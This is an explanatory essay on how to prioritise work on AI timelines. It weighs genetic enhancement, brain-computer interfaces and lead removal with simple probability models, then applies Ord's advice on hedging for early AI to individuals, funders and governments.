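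Work on brain-computer interfaces supports the other two kinds of work least. Interfaces might provide data on human values, but a lack of such data doesn't seem to be the main reason AI systems go wrong. Detailed knowledge of the brain could also speed up AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his worry that people who try to copy a human brain into a computer may first produce a brain-like AI, which would probably be more dangerous than a copy. Speech implants need far less knowledge of the brain than a full copy does, so the worry applies weakly to them and more strongly to projects that aim to map how people think.

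All three compete for money, but they draw on different specialists. A neurosurgeon has little to offer a team that repairs software, and a stem cell biologist would need years of training to become a useful alignment researcher. Work in one area may also damage the reputation of the others. Another reader of *New cause area* objects that, because of the history of eugenics, even discussing genetic enhancement drives people away from effective altruism and damages its work on health in poor countries. Benson-Tilsen replies that he wants the technology to be voluntary and open to everyone. Those aims may not prevent the damage, so an organisation that needs public trust for its work on AI policy has a reason to leave enhancement to others.

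Other ways to raise intelligence may be much cheaper. A commenter in the discussion says that a charity that gets lead out of paint raises children's IQ for less than $1 a point. Nobody there checks the figure, but lead certainly harms children's brains, and removing it is a strong candidate for a no-regret policy. Benson-Tilsen welcomes the idea but wants more exceptionally intelligent people. Removing lead can prevent damage but can't take anyone beyond the ordinary range, and the children who benefit also need 20 years to grow up.

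### Getting a way out in 40 years instead of 50

Benson-Tilsen argues in *New cause area* that genetic work could still help even if AI is likely to arrive soon. He supposes that faster work on enhancement gives humanity a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50, and estimates that this lowers existential risk by "like a percentage point or something" even if the median date for AI is less than 15 years away.

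The reasoning is simple. The ten years make a difference only if dangerous AI arrives after year 40 and before year 50, so the benefit is the probability of that. If AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already, the median is about 13.5 years and the probability is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 12.9% − 7.7% ≈ 5.2%

With a 10% chance each year, the median falls to less than seven years and the probability to 1%. A smooth curve through Ord's figures gives a probability of about 4%. So one percentage point looks modest, even to someone who expects AI soon.

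*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) uses a fuller model that includes the time it takes to raise the researchers and do the research. Once a method of amplification exists, nothing happens for 20 years. The enhanced people then have to complete ten successive stages of research, each taking two years on average. The whole process takes about 40 years. AI again has a 5% chance of arriving each year.

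The researchers finish before AI arrives in 10.4% of cases if the method is ready in 5 years, and in 6.3% if it takes 15. Getting the method ten years sooner therefore adds 4.2 percentage points, and getting it in 5 years instead of 10 adds 2.3.

In the model, if governments reliably paused AI for ten years and then let it resume at the same 5% a year, the chance of finishing in time would rise from 10.4% to about 17%. Getting the method ten years sooner would then add 7 percentage points instead of 4.2, so each policy makes the other more valuable.

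But these are upper limits, because the model assumes that AI is certain to be catastrophic without the plan and that the enhanced researchers always succeed in the end. *The benefit of intervening sooner* says that readers should scale the results down for both reasons, and Benson-Tilsen has since called some of the assumptions "rather questionable". If AI arriving after 40 years had a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and enhanced researchers had a 40% chance of preventing it, the 4% benefit from Ord's forecast would fall to 4% × 25% × 40%, or 0.4 percentage points.

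Ten years is also a lot of time to save. If extra funding brought the way out forward by only one year, the benefit would be about 0.04 percentage points. On the same assumptions, that is still equivalent to more than 3 million lives among people alive today, so the date alone doesn't make the work pointless.

A percentage point is therefore possible but optimistic. The largest uncertainty is whether the effect is positive, because enhanced people might speed up AI instead of making it safer. Benson-Tilsen has written about that possibility and isn't sure, though he thinks the work is likely to help. A similar chance of harm would cancel an expected benefit of 0.04 points. The benefit also has to be compared with what the same money could do elsewhere. A five-year safety project would need to lower the risk by only 0.04 points to match it.

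### What one person, a funder and a government should conclude

Ord recommends hedging against early AI, because people are least prepared for it, by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify. He thinks the people already working on AI safety may have gone further and be betting on an early date, while governments and most other institutions still do too little.

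A calculation shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and work aimed at this case does three times as much good as work aimed at later dates, because fewer people are doing it and the companies involved are known. The weights are then 20 × 3 = 60 for early dates and 80 × 1 = 80 for later ones. If the benefits of effort grow logarithmically, the best plan is to divide effort in proportion to the weights, which gives 43% to early dates. If the future is also worth 40% more when AI comes around 2035, the share for early dates falls to about 35%. Both shares are well above 20%, but they still leave most of the effort for later dates.

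Another reason to lean towards early dates is that preparing too early usually wastes less than preparing too late. A researcher who prepares for AI in 2028 still has useful skills and colleagues if it comes in 2035, whereas a plan that needs until 2050 is useless if AI comes in 2028. The exceptions are plans that do damage if AI is late, such as racing to build it first or publicly predicting a disaster by a date that then passes without one.

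Wiblin reports Ord's view that individuals should specialise while the whole community covers the range of dates, so one person doesn't have to divide their time in these proportions. Someone who already knows the field and can start today should probably work on scenarios where AI arrives early. Someone with a rare opportunity to build an institution or rise to a senior government post over ten years should probably take it. A geneticist who is far better at that work than at anything else might do the most good by continuing it, particularly if it also prevents disease. Ord warns against choosing a shorter plan to avoid feeling foolish if AI overtakes a longer one. Since a project can fail and still have been the best choice, this rules out minimax regret as a guide to careers.

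Funders have more reason to think about the 2030s. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety if AI research is automated by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. By 2035 they would have had that time, and funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers. People who want to improve the future, and not only prevent a takeover, should consider even later dates. Funders can wait for these opportunities while paying now for what will make them possible, such as training and research groups.

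A large funder could also give a small share to genetic work with other benefits, such as research on lab-made eggs. Brain-computer interfaces need charitable money less, because commercial investors already pay for much of the work.

A government can't specialise as a person can, because it is responsible for its citizens whichever date turns out to be right. It should give priority to measures that can be ready soon, where it has the least time to correct a mistake, and start slower ones alongside them. Working out how to verify a treaty, for example, is slow. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove that they were giving up bombers, they sawed the planes in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could photograph them. Wiblin quotes Ord as saying that such ideas come only after people have thought about a problem for quite a long time. Similar ideas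 for AI chips may take years to find, and nobody will find them during a fast takeoff.

Genetics and interfaces fit better in a government's health budget, where officials can judge them by what they do for patients and parents. Benson-Tilsen wants a "motivational firewall" between his hopes for AI safety and what parents are asked to do, so that nobody can use the danger from AI to pressure couples. A health ministry would provide that firewall if it had to justify every programme by its benefit to the families who use it.
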